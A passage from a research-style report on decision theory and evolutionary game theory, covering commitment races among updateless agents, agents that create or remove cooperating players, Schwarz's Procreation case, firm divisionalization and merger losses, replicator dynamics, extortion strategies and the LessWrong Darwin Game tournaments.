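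Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argues that updateless agents are badly placed to avoid such races. If an updateless agent starts out believing that the others will probably give way, the best policy by its prior may be to commit aggressively and never reconsider. The others may start with the same belief about it. Each then commits, and they all end up in the conflict they had expected to avoid.

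Defenders of updatelessness reply that it doesn't require an agent to remain ignorant. A policy can specify a response to anything the agent might learn, including what other agents are like, so an updateless agent can learn whatever it wants and still respond as it would have chosen to in advance. One commenter on *Is it possible for all possible priors to converge on optimal behavior* went further and thought commitment races were the kind of failure updatelessness should fix.

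Soto accepts that an updateless agent can learn. He thinks the difficulty is deciding when its actions should depend on what it learns about others. If it adapts to their behaviour, it can avoid a collision, but they may exploit its willingness to adapt. No rule settles this independently of the agent's beliefs, so agents with different priors may choose policies that clash. Appealing to a prior good enough to allow for this doesn't help much because, in the words of another contribution to that discussion, "eventually your prior needs to end". The prior will probably end long before the agent knows enough to commit itself permanently, especially in a world with many other agents.

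Yudkowsky is more optimistic. As Soto paraphrases him in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, superintelligent agents would surely be clever enough to reach an outcome that none of them could improve on without making another worse off. Soto agrees that it is usually sensible to expect such agents to solve problems that seem impossible to people. But he doubts that this applies to bargaining, because the other parties would be equally clever and so equally hard to predict.

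His objection has little force against a single brand of identical timeless agents. They have nobody to bargain with, because unconditional cooperators never respond to what they do. The objection is much stronger when several brands share the same cooperators. Even if every brand is selfish and updateless, one may treat the two generations as equally likely while another gives equal weight to every timeless agent that will exist. The first will want founders to exploit the cooperators and the second will want founders to spare them, so the brands disagree about whether restraint would gain them anything, let alone how to divide the gain.

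## Creating or removing players directly

In the offspring games, timeless agents could change the population only through the way they played. Steady farming couldn't beat universal cooperation there because the cooperators had to replace themselves by having children. An agent that can manufacture cooperators doesn't have that limit. It has to work out whether it would gain at least as much from a new cooperator as it loses by making one, and whether it would do better to make some other kind of player. The prisoner's dilemma figures below were calculated for this report, using payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

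### What a new cooperator is worth

Suppose an agent can give up k points to create an unconditional cooperator and then play n games against it. The agent defects every time and earns T in each game, so it gains by creating the cooperator if nT is greater than k. If T is 3, k must be below 3 for a single game. If the cooperator has a 90% chance of lasting from each game to the next, the agent can expect ten games, and k must be below 30.

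This assumes that the agent would otherwise have had no game at all. If the cooperator takes the place of an opponent against whom the agent would have earned v, the agent gains only T − v per game. A selfish agent should pay at most the following for a new opponent that lasts one game:

| New player | In an extra game | In place of a defector | In place of a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 3 | 2 | 1 |
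| Copy of the agent | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Unconditional defector | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The first column depends on where zero lies on the payoff scale. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma this doesn't matter, because adding the same number to all four payoffs leaves every choice between cooperating and defecting unchanged. But an agent that creates players also chooses how many games to play, so zero has to stand for playing no game. In the usual story about two prisoners, the best result is to go free, and someone without an accomplice is already free, so they would gain nothing by creating one to betray.

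The table also gives the value of removing a player if a better one takes their place. Without a replacement, the agent loses a point by removing even an unconditional defector, because it would still have scored 1 from mutual defection.

### Where the points come from

A newly created player owns nothing except what its maker or the environment has given it. The payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 illustrate this if we suppose that each player receives 1 point for taking part, and that a player cooperates by giving up that point so that the other receives 2. An agent that exploits a cooperator therefore keeps its own point and gets 2 more from the cooperator's gift.

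If the environment gives points to both players and doubles the gift, the agent collects 3 points and spends only k. If the agent has to supply the cooperator's point itself, it gains 2 before subtracting k. If nobody doubles the gift or gives anyone points for taking part, the agent gives the cooperator a point, gets the same point back, and loses k.

So the agent profits from creating a cooperator only if someone else subsidises the game, or if the cooperator, like a productive machine, can turn what it is given into something worth more. If the game is subsidised, the cooperator is a means of collecting the subsidy. The agent could collect part of that subsidy by creating a defector instead, since an extra game is worth 1 point even if both players defect.

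The gain from creating a cooperator also depends on whether the total subsidy grows with the number of players. If the environment distributes a fixed sum, an extra cooperator doesn't increase the total, and its creator gains only at the expense of other players. Those players then have the same reason to create cooperators of their own.

### A cooperator or a copy

A selfish agent that can create either a cooperator or a copy of itself prefers the cooperator if creating either one reduces its payoff by the same amount. It earns T = 3 by exploiting the cooperator and R = 2 by cooperating with the copy.

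An agent that counts its copies' points as its own prefers the copy to a cooperator it can exploit. The agent and its copy earn 2R = 4 together, compared with 3 for an agent that exploits a cooperator, so it should be willing to give up as much as one point more for a copy than for a cooperator. An agent that gives the copy's points only partial weight prefers the copy when that weight is above one half, the same threshold as for sparing a cooperator.

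The difference grows in larger groups. Suppose an agent can fill nine places with any mixture of copies and cooperators, and each of the ten players then plays every other player once.

| Timeless agents | Cooperators | Points per timeless agent | Timeless agents' total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 27 | 27 |
| 2 | 8 | 26 | 52 |
| 5 | 5 | 23 | 115 |
| 9 | 1 | 19 | 171 |
| 10 | 0 | 18 | 180 |

A selfish agent and an agent that wants the highest average for its own kind both fill all nine places with cooperators. An agent that wants the highest total fills them with copies of itself.

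Even if T is more than twice R, a cooperator need not be a better choice than a copy that takes the same resources to create. With T = 5, R = 2 and S = 0, exploiting a cooperator earns 5, while two copies that cooperate with each other earn only 4 together. But if the copies can tell which of them is the original, they can agree that the original will defect and the other will cooperate. Together they then earn T + S, which is also 5.

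A selfish agent might also consider removing an existing copy so that a cooperator takes its place. The agent would then earn 3 points instead of 2. However, the copy reasons in the same way and will try to remove the agent. If each is equally likely to succeed, the agent can expect ½ × 3 = 1.5 points from attacking and 2 from leaving the copy alone. Attacking is better only if T is more than twice R, which is also the condition for an agent that counts its copies' points to prefer a cooperator.

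This argument requires the agent to be uncertain which of them will survive. A selfish TDT agent that already knows it will win has no such reason to hold back, but a selfish UDT agent still has one if, under its prior, it could equally well have been the loser.

### Cooperators that exist only if the agent will spare them

Someone other than the agent may create the cooperators. Suppose a maker creates an unconditional cooperator only if it predicts that the agent will cooperate with that player. If the maker creates nobody, the agent has no game to play and gets 0. This is like Parfit's hitchhiker, who gets a ride only if the driver predicts that he will later pay. Here, the agent gets a game only if the maker predicts that it will give up the extra point it could get by exploiting the cooperator.

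If the maker is right with probability q, whichever policy the agent has, then an agent that spares cooperators meets one with probability q and expects 2q points. An agent that exploits cooperators meets one only if the maker is wrong, so it expects 3(1 − q) points. Sparing them is better if q is greater than 3/5.

The agent needs a better predictor if it can play someone else instead. If it would otherwise play a defector and earn 1, sparing cooperators is worth 1 + q and exploiting them is worth 3 − 2q, so sparing them is better only if q is greater than 2/3.

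| Maker's accuracy | Spare (otherwise no game) | Exploit (otherwise no game) | Spare (otherwise a defector) | Exploit (otherwise a defector) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 60% | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| 75% | 1.50 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 1.50 |
| 90% | 1.80 | 0.30 | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| 99% | 1.98 | 0.03 | 1.99 | 1.02 |

In general, if the agent would otherwise earn v, the maker's accuracy must exceed (T − v)/(T + R − 2v). This threshold is 75% when v = 1.5 and 100% when v = 2, which is what the agent would earn from playing a copy. An agent with plenty of copies to play gains nothing from a cooperator it isn't allowed to exploit, so it has no reason to refrain from exploiting one.

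The maker may also be better at recognising one policy than the other. When the alternative is no game, an agent does better by sparing cooperators if the maker creates them more than one and a half times as often for agents that spare them as for agents that exploit them. For example, sparing them is better if the maker creates a cooperator for 3% of agents that spare them and 1% of agents that exploit them, even though it usually creates nobody.

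A CDT agent exploits any cooperator it meets, because its choice can't undo the cooperator's creation. A UDT agent compares the policies of exploiting and sparing the cooperator, and spares it if the maker predicts accurately enough. A TDT agent should spare it too, since the maker's prediction depends on the same computation as the agent's choice. But as with the hitchhiker, a TDT agent that first updates on the cooperator's existence may regard the cooperator's creation as settled and exploit it, unless the meeting might be the maker's simulation.

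An agent that spares these cooperators causes the maker to create more of them, but it isn't farming them, because it never exploits them. Exploitation becomes worthwhile only if the maker tolerates some of it. If the maker predicts the agent perfectly and will still create cooperators when it expects the agent to exploit one in ten of them, the agent's best policy is to exploit exactly one in ten, for an average of 2.1 points per game.

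### Schwarz's Procreation case

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on functional decision theory (FDT) in *On Functional Decision Theory*. His Procreation case involves an agent whose existence may depend on its policy. Someone is deciding whether to have a child. They know that having one would make their life miserable, but they would much rather live miserably than not exist. They also have reason to believe that their father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT.

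An FDT agent in this position reasons that if FDT recommended not having children, its father would probably have had none and the agent wouldn't exist. So it has a child and is miserable. A CDT agent with the same father already exists whatever it decides, so it remains childless and happy.

Suppose a happy life is worth 100, a miserable one 60, and never existing 0. If FDT recommended against having children, there is a probability r that the agent would never have existed. Having a child is worth 60, and not having one is worth 100(1 − r). The FDT agent therefore has a child if r is greater than 40%.

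A commenter under Schwarz's post objected that the case leads to an infinite regress. The father had a child because the grandfather would otherwise have had none, and so on back to a first ancestor, who had no such reason and would have remained childless, leaving no descendants to face the choice. Schwarz replied that he hadn't meant the case to be deterministic. A first ancestor might also have had a child because he mistakenly believed that his own father had faced the same choice. The regress makes it harder to explain how such a family began, but it doesn't make the case impossible.

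Another reply is that the case is unfair because the FDT agent's father shares its theory and the CDT agent's father doesn't, so the two agents face different problems. The case can be changed so that each father follows the same theory as his child. If fathers who decide against children still have one by accident 10% of the time, a CDT agent's expected value before birth is 0.1 × 100 = 10, compared with 60 for an FDT agent. But among those actually born, CDT agents are still happier, with 100 each instead of 60.

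*Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* continues a long dispute with Heighn, a defender of FDT, over whether Schwarz's case is unfair. It treats as obvious that being rational can sometimes leave an agent worse off if the world is rigged to give rational agents worse payoffs. That would explain how a rational agent can do worse, but it doesn't determine which of the two agents is rational.

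In the revised case, as in the offspring game, which theory does better depends on whether one compares totals or averages. FDT does better if people who are never born count as having received nothing, and CDT does better if one compares only the people who exist. Someone already deciding whether to have a child may reasonably say that their own birth is no longer in question.

Some defenders of FDT deny even this. In the LessWrong discussion under *On Functional Decision Theory (Wolfgang Schwarz)*, which mainly concerned another of Schwarz's examples, one participant argued that a blackmail victim doesn't know whether they exist, and that their decision determines whether they do. Another replied that someone can be unsure whether they are a simulation, but that there seems to be no room for doubt that they exist.

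An agent that makes a cooperator doesn't raise this difficulty, because the agent exists under either policy and only the cooperator's existence depends on the policy. Schwarz would probably still say that the agent should exploit the cooperator once it exists. In his blackmail example, a victim can avoid ruin by paying $1, but an FDT agent refuses because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz asks how that is relevant to someone who is already being blackmailed.

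Several LessWrong readers answered that the situation in which an FDT agent loses can't arise, since nobody would blackmail it. Others in the discussion pointed out that this is true only if blackmailers never make mistakes. Similarly, an agent that exploits cooperators never meets one if the cooperators' maker is infallible. If the maker is right 90% of the time, the agent meets a cooperator in 10% of cases and earns 3, more than an agent that spares cooperators ever gets from one. Exploiting cooperators is still the worse policy, because the agent gets nothing in the other 90% of cases.

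Schwarz accepts that an engineer designing an agent should consider which situations its dispositions will lead it into. An engineer who expected the agent to meet the cooperators' maker would have a reason to build one that spares cooperators. The same engineer would have no reason to build an agent that has a child in Procreation, because the child's design doesn't affect the father's choice. So one can accept the argument for sparing cooperators and still reject FDT's answer in Procreation.

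The engineer wouldn't need FDT for this either. Schwarz's preferred design is a CDT agent that cares what happens to others. If that agent cares enough about the cooperator, it will spare the cooperator without reasoning about predictions, and an accurate maker will foresee that.

In Procreation, an FDT agent has a child because the same decision, made a generation earlier, was responsible for its own existence. It does not expect to exploit the child or to gain anything from it in the future.

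### Firms that create their own competitors

Economists have studied a related problem, in which firms choose how many independent competitors to create. In Cournot competition, firms sell the same product and each chooses how much to produce, taking the others' output as given. The price falls as total output rises. A firm can split itself into independent divisions that compete with one another and with its rivals, and it keeps all the divisions' profits.

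Let the price be a − Z, where Z is total output, and let each unit cost c to make. If there are N independent sellers, each produces (a − c)/(N + 1) and earns (a − c)²/(N + 1)². A firm with m divisions, whose rivals have t divisions between them, therefore earns

m(a − c)²/(m + t + 1)².

This rises with m until m = t + 1, then falls. So if divisions cost nothing to set up, a firm does best with one more division than its rivals have in total.

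Two firms can't both have one more division than the other. On a scale where a monopoly would earn 100, they might respond to each other as follows:

| Firm A's divisions | Firm B's divisions | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 22.2 | 33.3 |
| 4 | 3 | 25.0 | 18.8 |
| 4 | 5 | 16.0 | 20.0 |

Each step raises the profit of the firm that takes it and lowers the other's by more. No finite number of divisions is stable, and profits shrink towards zero. *Oligopolistic Competition Among Groups* (Corchón 1991) showed in two examples that firms free to divide end up in perfect competition, however few there are. *On the competitive effects of divisionalization* (Corchón and González-Maestre 2000) extended this to other demand curves, provided there are enough firms, with the number needed depending on the curve's shape.

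A firm divides itself because independent divisions together produce more than a single firm would, which leads its rivals to produce less. The divisions produce more because each one considers how its output affects the price of its own sales, but not the price of what the other divisions sell. According to *Divide and conquer* (Polasky 1992), if only one firm can divide, the outcome is the same as if it could commit to an output before its rivals chose theirs. In the table, that firm's profit rises from 44.4 to 50.

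Even a modest cost per division stops the escalation. However, Baye, Crocker and Ju (1996), in *Divisionalization, Franchising, and Divestiture Incentives in Oligopoly*, found that firms still create costly divisions and earn less by doing so, although society as a whole gains. In an example based on the model in *Cost Heterogeneity and Strategic Divisionalization* (Iwasa and Kikuchi, 2007), each division costs 3.2 on the scale above. Two identical firms then settle on two divisions each and earn 25.6 each after paying for them, compared with 41.2 if they had one division each.

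*On the Social (Sub)Optimality of Divisionalization under Product Differentiation* (Lambertini and Pignataro, 2019) analyzes the simpler choice between having one division and having two. If the firms' products are identical and the second division is free, the choice is a prisoner's dilemma in which dividing is defecting, with T = 50, R = 44.4, P = 32 and S = 25. Both firms divide if the second division costs less than about 5.6, and neither does if it costs more than 7. Between those costs, each firm prefers to do what the other does. If the products are sufficiently different, even a free second division isn't worth having, because it takes more business from the firm's own first division than it gains from the rival.

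### Why removing competitors often loses money

A merger, the reverse of division, removes an independent competitor, although no factory has to close. Salant, Switzer and Reynolds (1980) showed in *Losses from Merger* that merging firms usually don't benefit in the linear Cournot model, even though they could carry on producing exactly as before. The working paper became the journal article *Losses From Horizontal Merger* in 1983.

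On the same scale, three identical firms earn 25 each. If two of them merge, the two remaining sellers earn 44.4 each. The merged firm earns 5.6 less than the 50 its parts used to earn together, while the outside firm earns 19.4 more than before. The merged firm cuts its output to raise the price, and the outside firm takes advantage of this by producing more.

Under these assumptions, Salant and colleagues found that a merger involving fewer than 80% of the firms in an industry always loses money. The threshold is lowest with five firms, where a merger of four exactly breaks even. With ten firms, at least nine must merge to gain. A merger of all the firms is always profitable because no outside firms are left to increase output in response.

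The model leaves out some reasons for merging, such as the chance to save on fixed costs by closing a factory. But those savings have to be larger than the loss caused by the outsiders' response, and many historical mergers were unprofitable, according to the paper.

### Where the comparison with exploitation fails

A new division and a new cooperator benefit their creators in different ways. The division keeps none of its profit, but it isn't exploited, since it pursues the profit it was set up to earn. Its owner gains because rival firms reduce their output. An agent that exploits an unconditional cooperator gains from the cooperator's own move, even if there are no rivals.

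An extra game can also increase the total points available, while an extra division never increases the industry's total profit. Economic escalation is therefore a better guide to cases where several agents compete for a fixed subsidy and can each create cooperators to claim more of it. The losses from merger are harder to apply. An unconditional cooperator doesn't change its behaviour when one of its exploiters disappears, so only another exploiter could take advantage of the vacancy.

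The divisions must also compete with one another. If a timeless agent staffed them with copies of itself that all cared about the parent firm's total profit, they would restrict their output together, just as the undivided firm did, and the firm would gain nothing by dividing. The agent would have to use a different kind of agent, or copies that each care only about their own division.

Timeless agents could avoid the escalation if copies of the same agent ran both parent firms. The copies would choose the same number of divisions, so each parent would earn 44.4 with one division, 32 with two and 24.5 with three, and they would leave both firms undivided. But if a CDT agent ran the other firm and its choice didn't depend on the timeless agent's, the timeless agent would have the same reason to divide its firm as any other agent.

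## Exploiters and cooperators in evolutionary models and tournaments

Evolutionary game theory mostly studies populations in which nobody plans anything, whereas a firm that divides itself does so on purpose. Each type in these populations becomes more or less common according to its score. The models therefore describe what happens to unconditional cooperators when no exploiter is trying to preserve them.

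### How defectors use up cooperators

The replicator equation is the continuous version of the earlier generation-by-generation rule. If a type makes up a share x of the population and has an average payoff f, and the whole population's average payoff is F, then x changes at the rate x(f − F). With only two types, this rate equals x(1 − x) times the difference between their average payoffs.

Suppose that x is the share of unconditional cooperators, that everyone else always defects, and that players meet at random in pairs. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a cooperator averages 2x and a defector averages 3x + (1 − x) = 1 + 2x. The defectors lead by exactly one point whatever the shares, so the cooperators' share changes at the rate −x(1 − x). A population that starts with 1% defectors develops as follows:

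| Time | Cooperators' share | Payoff per cooperator | Payoff per defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1.98 | 2.98 |
| 2 | 93% | 1.86 | 2.86 |
| 4 | 64% | 1.29 | 2.29 |
| 6 | 20% | 0.39 | 1.39 |
| 8 | 3% | 0.06 | 1.06 |

A defector that lived through the whole process would collect about 9.2 points more than it could have earned among defectors alone, 7.8 of them before the cooperators' share fell to half. *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback* (Weitz, Eksin and colleagues, 2016) uses the same equation with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Defectors then lead by 1 + x, where x is the cooperators' share, so they displace the cooperators even faster.

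The equation tracks only relative success. Adding ten points to every payoff would change nothing. A population of defectors earning 1 each is as large as the population of cooperators earning 2 each that it replaced. Exploiters who replace cooperators therefore lose a source of payoffs, but their numbers don't fall.

### When the population can shrink

In a public goods game, each of N players can contribute an amount c to a common pool. The pool is multiplied by r and divided equally among all N players, including those who contributed nothing. *Directed migration shapes cooperation in spatial ecological public goods games* explains that everyone is tempted to contribute nothing if r is smaller than N, because a player gets back only r/N of its own contribution. With r = 5, a player in a group of eight recovers 0.625 of each point it contributes, while a player in a group of four recovers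 1.25, so contributing is worthwhile in the smaller group even for a selfish player.

Hauert, Holmes and Doebeli (2006), in *Evolutionary games and population dynamics*, let the size of these groups depend on how crowded the population is. Cooperators have density x, defectors have density y, and the remaining space z = 1 − x − y is empty. In Hauert's summary of the model, players die at a constant rate d. They reproduce at a basic rate b plus whatever they earn in the game, but only if there is empty space for their offspring. The cooperators' density therefore changes at the rate

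x[z(b + f) − d],

where f is their average payoff, and the same formula with the defectors' density and payoff applies to them.

When defectors spread, payoffs fall, so births no longer replace deaths and population density drops. Players then interact in smaller groups, where cooperators get back a larger share of what they contribute. Cooperators become more common, the population grows, groups become larger again, and defectors regain their advantage. If d is continually adjusted to keep density constant, this feedback disappears and the model reduces to the ordinary replicator equation.

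Whether the two types can live together depends mainly on r. In a correction to the original analysis, Hauert and colleagues place the point at which a steady mixture loses its stability at

r = N(N^(1/(N−1)) − 1),

where N is now the largest possible group. For groups of up to eight, this is about 2.77. In their examples with d = 0.5 and c = 1, cooperators and defectors coexist steadily at r = 5, unless the population starts out very sparse or with too many defectors. At r = 2.3, the whole population dies out, exploiters included. Just below the threshold, at r = 2.76, the numbers of both types rise and fall indefinitely. The original paper had missed these permanent cycles, which occur only in a very narrow range of r.

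The cooperators survive here because in a small group a cooperator benefits from its own contribution. In the ordinary two-player prisoner's dilemma, a player never gets back any of what it gives. Zhang and Hui (2011), in *Eco-Evolutionary Feedback and the Invasion of Cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, found that even if population size responds to play, cooperation in such games still requires cooperators to meet one another more often than they would by chance. High mortality makes it easier for cooperators to invade. In orthonormal's offspring game too, a cooperator gives itself no children, so a smaller population wouldn't help it survive.

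### When the payoffs themselves change

Weitz and colleagues keep the size of the population fixed and let play change the environment instead. The environment has a state n between 0 (depleted) and 1 (replete). Cooperators restore it and defectors degrade it, so that n changes at the rate

n(1 − n)[θx − (1 − x)],

where x is again the cooperators' share and θ measures how quickly cooperators restore the environment compared with how quickly defectors degrade it. In a replete environment the game is a prisoner's dilemma. In a depleted one, cooperating earns more than defecting whatever the other player does, and in between the payoffs are a weighted average of the two.

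In the simplest version, the depleted game swaps the payoffs for cooperating and defecting. Cooperators restore the environment, defectors multiply in it and deplete it, and then cooperators spread again. This cycle repeats exactly, and its size depends on where the population started. It surrounds an equilibrium where n is one half and cooperators make up 1/(1 + θ) of the population, which is a third if cooperators restore the environment twice as fast as defectors degrade it.

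If the two games are less symmetrical, the swings either grow or die away. Let the subscript 1 stand for the replete environment and 0 for the depleted one. The swings grow if

(P₁ − S₁)/(T₁ − R₁) > (S₀ − P₀)/(R₀ − T₀),

and the population settles into a steady mixture if the inequality is reversed. The left side compares the gain from defecting against a defector with the gain from defecting against a cooperator, when resources are plentiful. The right side makes the same comparison for the gain from cooperating when resources are scarce.

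In one of Weitz and colleagues' examples, defecting in the replete environment gains 0.25 against a defector and 0.5 against a cooperator, a ratio of 1/2. Cooperating in the depleted environment gains 0.25 against a defector and 1.5 against a cooperator, a ratio of 1/6. Because the second ratio is smaller, the swings grow, and the population spends longer and longer near each extreme before moving to the next. If cooperating with a defector in the depleted environment gained more than 0.75, the population would settle instead. Weitz and colleagues therefore conclude that avoiding the tragedy requires a reward for cooperating in a depleted environment even when others defect.

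The speed of environmental change does not affect whether their model oscillates, but *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks* finds that it matters a great deal if the environment has dynamics of its own, as a self-renewing fish stock does.

The cooperators in these cycles recover because the environment is depleted, not because any defector spares them. The model has no agent that controls all the defectors, but such an agent might have a reason to hold them back that timeless agents lack in the offspring games, because restraint would keep the environment replete as well as leave more cooperators. Whether restraint would be worthwhile depends on what the controlling agent wants and how quickly the environment recovers.

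### Extortion

An exploiter in a repeated game can leave its victim better off than mutual defection would and still take most of the gain. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that a player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can enforce a linear relation between its own long-run score and its opponent's, whatever the opponent does. The player only has to remember the last round and choose a probability of cooperating after each of its four possible results.

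For example, when the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, the extortioner always defects if its opponent defected in the previous round, and cooperates with probability 4/5 if its opponent cooperated.

1. If the opponent cooperates in a fraction y of all rounds, the extortioner cooperates in a fraction 0.8y.
2. With these payoffs, each player starts from 1 point per round, loses 1 when it cooperates and gains 2 when the other player does.
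3. The extortioner therefore averages 1 + 2y − 0.8y = 1 + 1.2y.
4. The opponent averages 1 + 1.6y − y = 1 + 0.6y.

An extortionate strategy keeps its surplus over the mutual-defection payoff at a fixed multiple of its opponent's surplus, whatever the opponent does. Press and Dyson gave an example with a multiple of three, in a game that pays 5 for exploiting the other player, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. The strategy cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after the opponent exploited it and 7/26 after it exploited the opponent, and it never cooperates after mutual defection. Against a player who always cooperates, it averages 3.73 per round and the other player averages 1.91, compared with 3 each under mutual cooperation.

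Against an unconditional cooperator, the extortioner in the simple case earns 2.2 points per round, less than the 3 it would earn by always defecting. Extortion has an advantage against opponents that adapt. Such an opponent can raise its own score only by cooperating more, from 1 point if it never cooperates to 1.6 if it always does. If it adjusts its play to earn as much as possible, it ends up cooperating in every round. The extortioner has then turned an existing player into something very like an unconditional cooperator, without creating or removing anyone. But an opponent that understands what is happening can refuse to cooperate until the terms improve, which lowers the extortioner's score more than its own.

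Two extortioners do badly together. Each cooperates only four fifths as often as the other, which is possible in the long run only if neither cooperates at all, so both earn 1. This matters as soon as scores determine numbers. If extortioners are a share e of the population and everyone else is an unconditional cooperator, the payoffs per head are:

- extortioners: 2.2 − 1.2e
- cooperators: 2 − 0.4e

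The two types do equally well when a quarter of the population are extortioners. Above that share, the victims do better than the extortioners because they still earn 2 from one another. The mixture is stable as long as no other type appears, so the exploiters keep a permanent stock of cooperators. But everyone averages 1.9, less than the 2 they would get if all cooperated, as the limit on steady exploitation requires. An unconditional defector that entered this population would average 2.5 by exploiting the cooperators that the extortioners' restraint had preserved, and would begin to take over.

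In 2013, Christian Hilbe, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found that natural selection does not settle on extortion in reasonably large populations, although extortion can help cooperation get started. The simple case suggests why. Extortioners earn as much as defectors in a population of defectors, so they can become common by chance. Once they are common, an unconditional cooperator earns 1.6 against them, while extortioners earn 1 from each other.

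Extortioners persist in very small populations, where outscoring a particular opponent matters more. They also do well when they and their victims belong to separate populations, such as a host species and the microbes that live inside it, because extortioners then never play one another. Hilbe and colleagues found that in this setting the population that evolves more slowly has the advantage.

### The Darwin Game

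People have also designed exploiters for tournaments in which a strategy's score determines how many copies of it play in the next round. Zvi Mowshowitz took part in one in a college class in 2001, and lsusr (2020) announced a new version for LessWrong readers in *The Darwin Game*.

Each entrant submits a program, which starts with 100 copies in a common pool. Programs from the pool meet at random in matches, often against their own copies. In each turn of a match, both programs pick a number between 0 and 5. Each scores the number it picked if the total is 5 or less, and otherwise neither scores. Two programs that take turns picking 2 and 3 average 2.5 each. After all the matches, a program's share of the points becomes its share of the pool for the next round.

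An attacker in this game always chooses 3. A program that gives way chooses 2 in reply, because 2 points are better than none. The attacker then earns 3, half a point more than from an even split. If both programs choose 3, neither earns anything.

Suppose a pool contains only attackers, which always choose 3, and yielders, which give way to attackers at once but split evenly with one another. If yielders make up a share g of the pool, attackers average 3g points per turn and yielders average 2 + 0.5g. The pool settles at 80% yielders and 20% attackers, all averaging 2.4 points. As with extortion, the victims survive and the attackers earn less than the 2.5 points of an even split. If attackers recognise their own copies and split evenly with them, they always average half a point more than yielders and eventually replace them all.

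Mowshowitz's class submitted about 30 programs, which played matches of 102 turns. A student named David organised a coalition whose members agreed that their programs would open with 2, 0, 2 as a signal, cooperate with any program that gave the same signal, and play 3 against all others. Such programs are CliqueBots that recognise one another by behaviour instead of source code. David and two others submitted programs that gave the signal but also cooperated with outsiders. By Mowshowitz's recollection, these three programs rose from 100 copies to about 130 in the first round, his own rose to about 109, and those of the loyal members fell to about 98.

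The loyal members, whom the professor called the defectors' "packed lunch", then died out, along with the other attackers. Four programs, Mowshowitz's and the three defectors', soon made up the whole pool, and all four cooperated with one another. Their ranking depended on how quickly each could coordinate with its own copies, and David's program finished fourth.

The outcome could have been different if more programs had given way. Each outsider earned more by choosing 2 against a CliqueBot than by matching its 3, but choosing 2 also helped the CliqueBots grow. One reader modeled a simplified pool of CliqueBots, cooperators that gave way and cooperators that fought back. Starting at 28% of the pool, the CliqueBots won if 31% of the pool gave way and lost if only 30% did.

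Mowshowitz had designed his own program with this in mind. Against a persistent attacker, it alternated between 2 and 3, which earned it an average of 1 point per turn. The attacker averaged 1.5, less than the 2.5 it could have earned by cooperating.

### The 2020 tournament

In lsusr's version, programs could read each other's source code, and matches lasted 100 turns. Eight entrants submitted clones that recognised one another by their code and were written to cooperate until round 90. A ninth entrant, Multicore, submitted EarlyBirdMimicBot, which falsely passed the clones' recognition test. Many of the 54 programs were fillers with very simple rules, including several that tended to play 0.

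Bugs invalidated the first two runs. In the valid run, according to the final instalment of *The Darwin Game*, a program called MeasureBot led for the first 20 rounds, and EarlyBirdMimicBot overtook it between rounds 21 and 40. The clones died out before round 90 and MeasureBot at round 436. By round 1208, EarlyBirdMimicBot made up the entire pool. A simple program by a player called Insub, designed to settle into an even split as quickly as possible, came second.

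MeasureBot's code included rules for exploiting weak players. If an opponent had chosen the same low number three times in a row, MeasureBot chose 5 minus that number. This rule probably contributed to its early lead, but it was useful only while such players remained. One commenter thought a program that identified and beat them more thoroughly would have built a bigger lead and might have kept it.

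Other programs could not have kept these players in the pool by declining to exploit them. A program that always chooses 0 scores 0 against everyone, so it leaves no copies. A program that always chooses 2 scores 2 against any opponent that chooses 3 or less, so an opponent that chooses 2 instead of 3 gives up a point without raising that program's score. Programs that cooperate well average about 2.5, so a program that always chooses 2 becomes rarer either way.

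Two entrants tried to create players that would yield to them. MeasureBot contained malware targeting any opponent that ran MeasureBot's code to predict its moves. The malware replaced the opponent's method of choosing moves with one that always returned 0, which let MeasureBot take 5 points per turn. Fear of such traps deterred most entrants from simulating their opponents. One commenter was surprised that MeasureBot did worse overall because AbstractSpyTreeBot, which did simulate its opponents, was in the tournament.

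Multicore entered additional programs called PasswordBots, which chose 2 against EarlyBirdMimicBot and 3 against the rest of the field. Each gave EarlyBirdMimicBot 3 points per turn instead of 2.5. Another participant pointed out that they could have chosen 0 and given it 5. Multicore explained that, to save time, EarlyBirdMimicBot considered only 2 and 3 when it simulated opponents. The PasswordBots died out like the other losing programs, and it isn't clear how much they contributed to the victory. A member of the clones' coalition thought the coalition had probably been instrumental in it.

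Trying to bully other programs into giving way was less promising. Multicore noted that only a couple of entrants' programs would give way in the early game, usually after ten or more turns of attack. If both sides earn nothing for ten turns, the attacker loses 25 points compared with an even split. If the opponent then gives way for the remaining 90 turns, the attacker gains 45. An attacker that can't tell in advance which opponents will give way therefore profits only if more than 25/45 of them (about 56%) do.

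### A strategy that infers what its partners value

The Bayesian Reciprocator has to work out from behaviour whether another player is an unconditional cooperator. In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025) define its utility as its own payoff plus every other player's payoff, each multiplied by the probability it assigns to that player also being a Bayesian Reciprocator. It starts with a probability of 50% and updates it by Bayes' rule after every action it sees.

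If helping costs 1 point and gives the other player 3, a Reciprocator helps when this probability is above one third. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, where cooperating costs 1 and gives 2, the probability has to be above one half. An agent that cares about a cooperator's points has the same threshold, but a Reciprocator's concern depends on who the other player seems to be.

In this model, an unconditional altruist values everyone's payoff as much as its own. As the Reciprocator becomes sure that its partner is an altruist, it stops caring about that partner and exploits the altruist, much as a timeless agent exploits an unconditional cooperator. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call the Reciprocator a "parochial cooperator".

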